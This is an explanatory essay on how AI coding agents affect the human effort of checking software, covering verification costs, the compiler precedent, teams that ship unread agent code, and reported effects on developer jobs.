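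Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, checking it costs $60, and the budget for checking is $50. An agent that costs $400 stays unused. After its cost has halved three times, the agent can do the task for $50, but checking still costs $60, which is over budget. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become true of more and more work. A company may use the agent anyway, because it keeps the savings while its customers bear part of the harm. According to Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini calls the result hidden risk and compares it to a debt that will eventually come due.

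Software developers, though, can partly control how soon errors show. A test that opens the reset link twice reveals the fault in seconds. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by classifying any check that becomes measurable, such as a unit test, as execution instead of verification. Human verification in their model is therefore whatever checking nobody has automated, and it is scarce by definition. The model explains why companies might release unchecked work, but it can't predict how many hours of checking a password reset will need in five years.

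### Two projections for 2031

Chen and Stratton have tried to estimate how much difference faster review would make. According to Woodruff, the November 2026 version of their paper simulates the next five years for software firms under two scenarios.

| Scenario | Software output by 2031 | Hours per unit if total hours stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Review continues at its current pace | +57.8%, then levels off | −37% |
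| Review speeds up as fast as coding | +341.4% | −77% |

The last column uses the same conversion that was applied to the field studies. Even the slow scenario contradicts reading (a), because hours per unit fall by more than a third. But it fits reading (b), because output stops growing once review limits it. In the fast scenario, each unit takes less than a quarter of the hours it takes now.

Woodruff warns that companies could chase the higher figure by making review look faster. A dashboard would show the same improvement whether a team shortened approval times with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving more changes automatically and setting a target for how soon they get merged. Checking effort can also go back up after it has fallen. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed mentioned outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company began to require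 a senior engineer's approval for all such code.

### Why hardly anyone reads compiler output

Compilers are the best precedent for people giving up a layer of checking. Hardly any programmer reads the machine code a compiler produces, because compilers are so rarely wrong that reading it is almost never worth the time. If agents became that reliable, people would have little reason to read their code either.

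A compiler has an easier job than a coding agent. It starts from a program written in a language with detailed rules, so people can usually agree on whether the translation is correct. Everyone who uses the compiler also helps test it, and one person's bug report can lead to a fix for everyone. An agent starts from a request that many programs would satisfy, and the code it writes for one team may have no other users.

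Programmers who trust their compiler still plan and test. A compiler would translate the code for Alger's faulty reset link perfectly, and the link would still be faulty. The compiler precedent therefore supports the idea that people can stop reading code, but not that they can stop deciding what it should do or testing it.

Reading an agent's code could stop saving time before agents become as reliable as compilers. Suppose reading a change takes three hours and has a 50% chance of catching a fault if there is one, and that each missed fault later takes *L* hours to deal with. Reading then saves time only if the chance of a fault is greater than 6/*L*. For a fault that takes 100 hours, the threshold is 6%, so a team could reasonably leave the code unread if the agent gets 19 changes in 20 right. For a fault that takes 1,000 hours, the agent would have to get more than 99.4% of changes right.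 The fivefold cut in corrective prompts from extra reasoning effort suggests that reliability is rising quickly in some settings, but the threshold is much harder to reach for logins and payments than for page layouts.

### Teams that ship code without reading it

Some companies have already stopped reading the code their agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the security company StrongDM have built agent-driven "factories" that develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some developers online have criticized the quality of public code from such factories, and others want people to keep control of merging or to review selected concerns.

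People who are banned from reading code can still test it, write specifications for it and watch how it behaves in use. Kun Chen, who ships around 40 pull requests a day and leaves most of them unread, puts the effort into detailed plans and an automated gate. To compare such teams with others, we would need to know how many hours they spend on each feature, including tests and later repairs, and how often their software fails.

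The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, reports two more cautious views. The company HumanLayer argues that "dark factories", which run without people, won't work for software until agents have much better ways to verify what they make. Austin Brown, a principal engineer, points out that two days of work may now take only two hours. That would save almost 90% of the time if nothing goes wrong, but he warns that the person who releases the code may understand it too poorly to fix a failure in the middle of the night.

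Even companies that want human review may not have enough people for it. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. At half an hour each, reviewing them all would occupy about 125 people full time. Datadog has an AI reviewer that looks only for reliability risks, such as a missing time limit, and ignores style.

InfoQ (2026) describes how an engineer named Stern would compromise between two ways of working with agents. In "white box" work, people read every line, but they can't keep up when agents write thousands of lines an hour. In "black box" work, they ship the agent's output with minimal verification. Stern prefers a "grey box", where people are responsible for the specification and for verifying the result, but not for reading everything in between. Human effort would then depend on the number of decisions and visible behaviors instead of the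 number of lines. Some programmers may already be moving this way. In the *Level Up!* study, only 14% of respondents disagreed that their code review had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, significantly fewer than agreed.

### Will agents take over the remaining decisions?

Researchers disagree about whether the human part of programming will eventually disappear. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) compares software development to a sandwich. People decide what to build, a person or an AI carries out the decision, and people deliver the result. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI shrinks the middle layer, but that greater capability alone won't automate the other two.

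Catalini and colleagues expect human effort to fall much further. They think human judgment may largely consist of processing data that nobody has yet recorded, and that agents will take over more of that judgment as they gain access to current information and learn continually from their own work. Liang considers this kind of continual learning the development most likely to overturn the proportional model, but as of March 2026 knew of no system that learned this way during a task. Liang quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who says that current models generalize dramatically worse than people but regards this as a solvable research problem.

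How far human effort can fall therefore depends largely on whether agents can learn what a particular company wants by working there, as new employees do. An agent that had read years of customer complaints might correctly predict whether a site's owner wants a password reset to log people out on other devices. The owner would still have the right to decide, but might need only a few seconds to confirm the prediction.

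Narayanan and Kapoor could thus be right that the outer layers need people, even if those people spend very little time on each feature. Their argument is mainly against the prediction of mass layoffs and doesn't establish a minimum number of hours. Some delivery work, such as talking to customers or negotiating with another department, may be hard to shorten. Other parts are mostly waiting, for instance to see how customers respond to a new page, which delays a project but takes little effort.

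### Less work per feature and the number of jobs

Total programming work is the number of features people build multiplied by the hours each one takes. If the hours per feature fall by half, total work stays the same when customers want twice as many features and rises by 50% when they want three times as many. We therefore can't tell from a fall in effort per feature whether there will be fewer jobs.

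In Chen and Stratton's fast scenario, output rises 4.4-fold. If that came entirely from higher productivity and customers wanted no more software than today, firms would need 77% fewer hours. Yamashita (2026), in the Japanese ITmedia news article *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算*, reports that engineers' employment falls by up to 76% by 2031 in the paper's simulation, depending on how well AI can review code. Any such figure depends heavily on how much more software people would buy if it were cheaper. They may not buy much more, since a flood of new apps in the app marketplaces didn't increase the total use of new apps.

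So far, the data show a shift between groups of developers more clearly than an overall decline.

| Measure, as reported in late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| US software job listings | +15% |
| Employment of young US developers | −20% |
| Developer postings for beginners, over four years | −27% |
| UK firms planning to hire more software staff | 48% of firms |

The first two figures come from Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), which says that senior and AI-related roles led the recovery in listings. The third comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that pay for senior developers jumped over the same period. The UK figure comes from The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture*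 (2026), which describes a report by CodeYourFuture, a nonprofit that trains people for technical jobs and so has an interest in good news about hiring.

We would expect this pattern if agents replaced routine coding and made experienced judgment more valuable, but it has other possible causes. Four years before the Burning Glass report, technology companies were coming out of a hiring boom, and coding agents weren't yet in wide use. Listings also measure advertised jobs, not the number of people employed. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted agents, though their estimate for engineers was imprecise. Companies may also blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "AI washing" and discuss the payments company Block, which cited AI when it announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026.

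Fewer beginners now could mean more effort per feature later, because of the loss of expertise that Gan warns about. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their formula, an expert with half the experience costs twice as much per check at the same wage. Agents might improve enough by then that companies need fewer experts, but a company that stops training beginners is relying on that improvement.

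Counts of developers' jobs also leave out the growing amount of programming done by people in other occupations. The number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and Johnston and colleagues found the fastest growth outside the tool's initial audience of software developers. An accountant who spends an afternoon having an agent build an invoice-sorting tool adds to the total human effort of programming, but still counts as an accountant in employment statistics.
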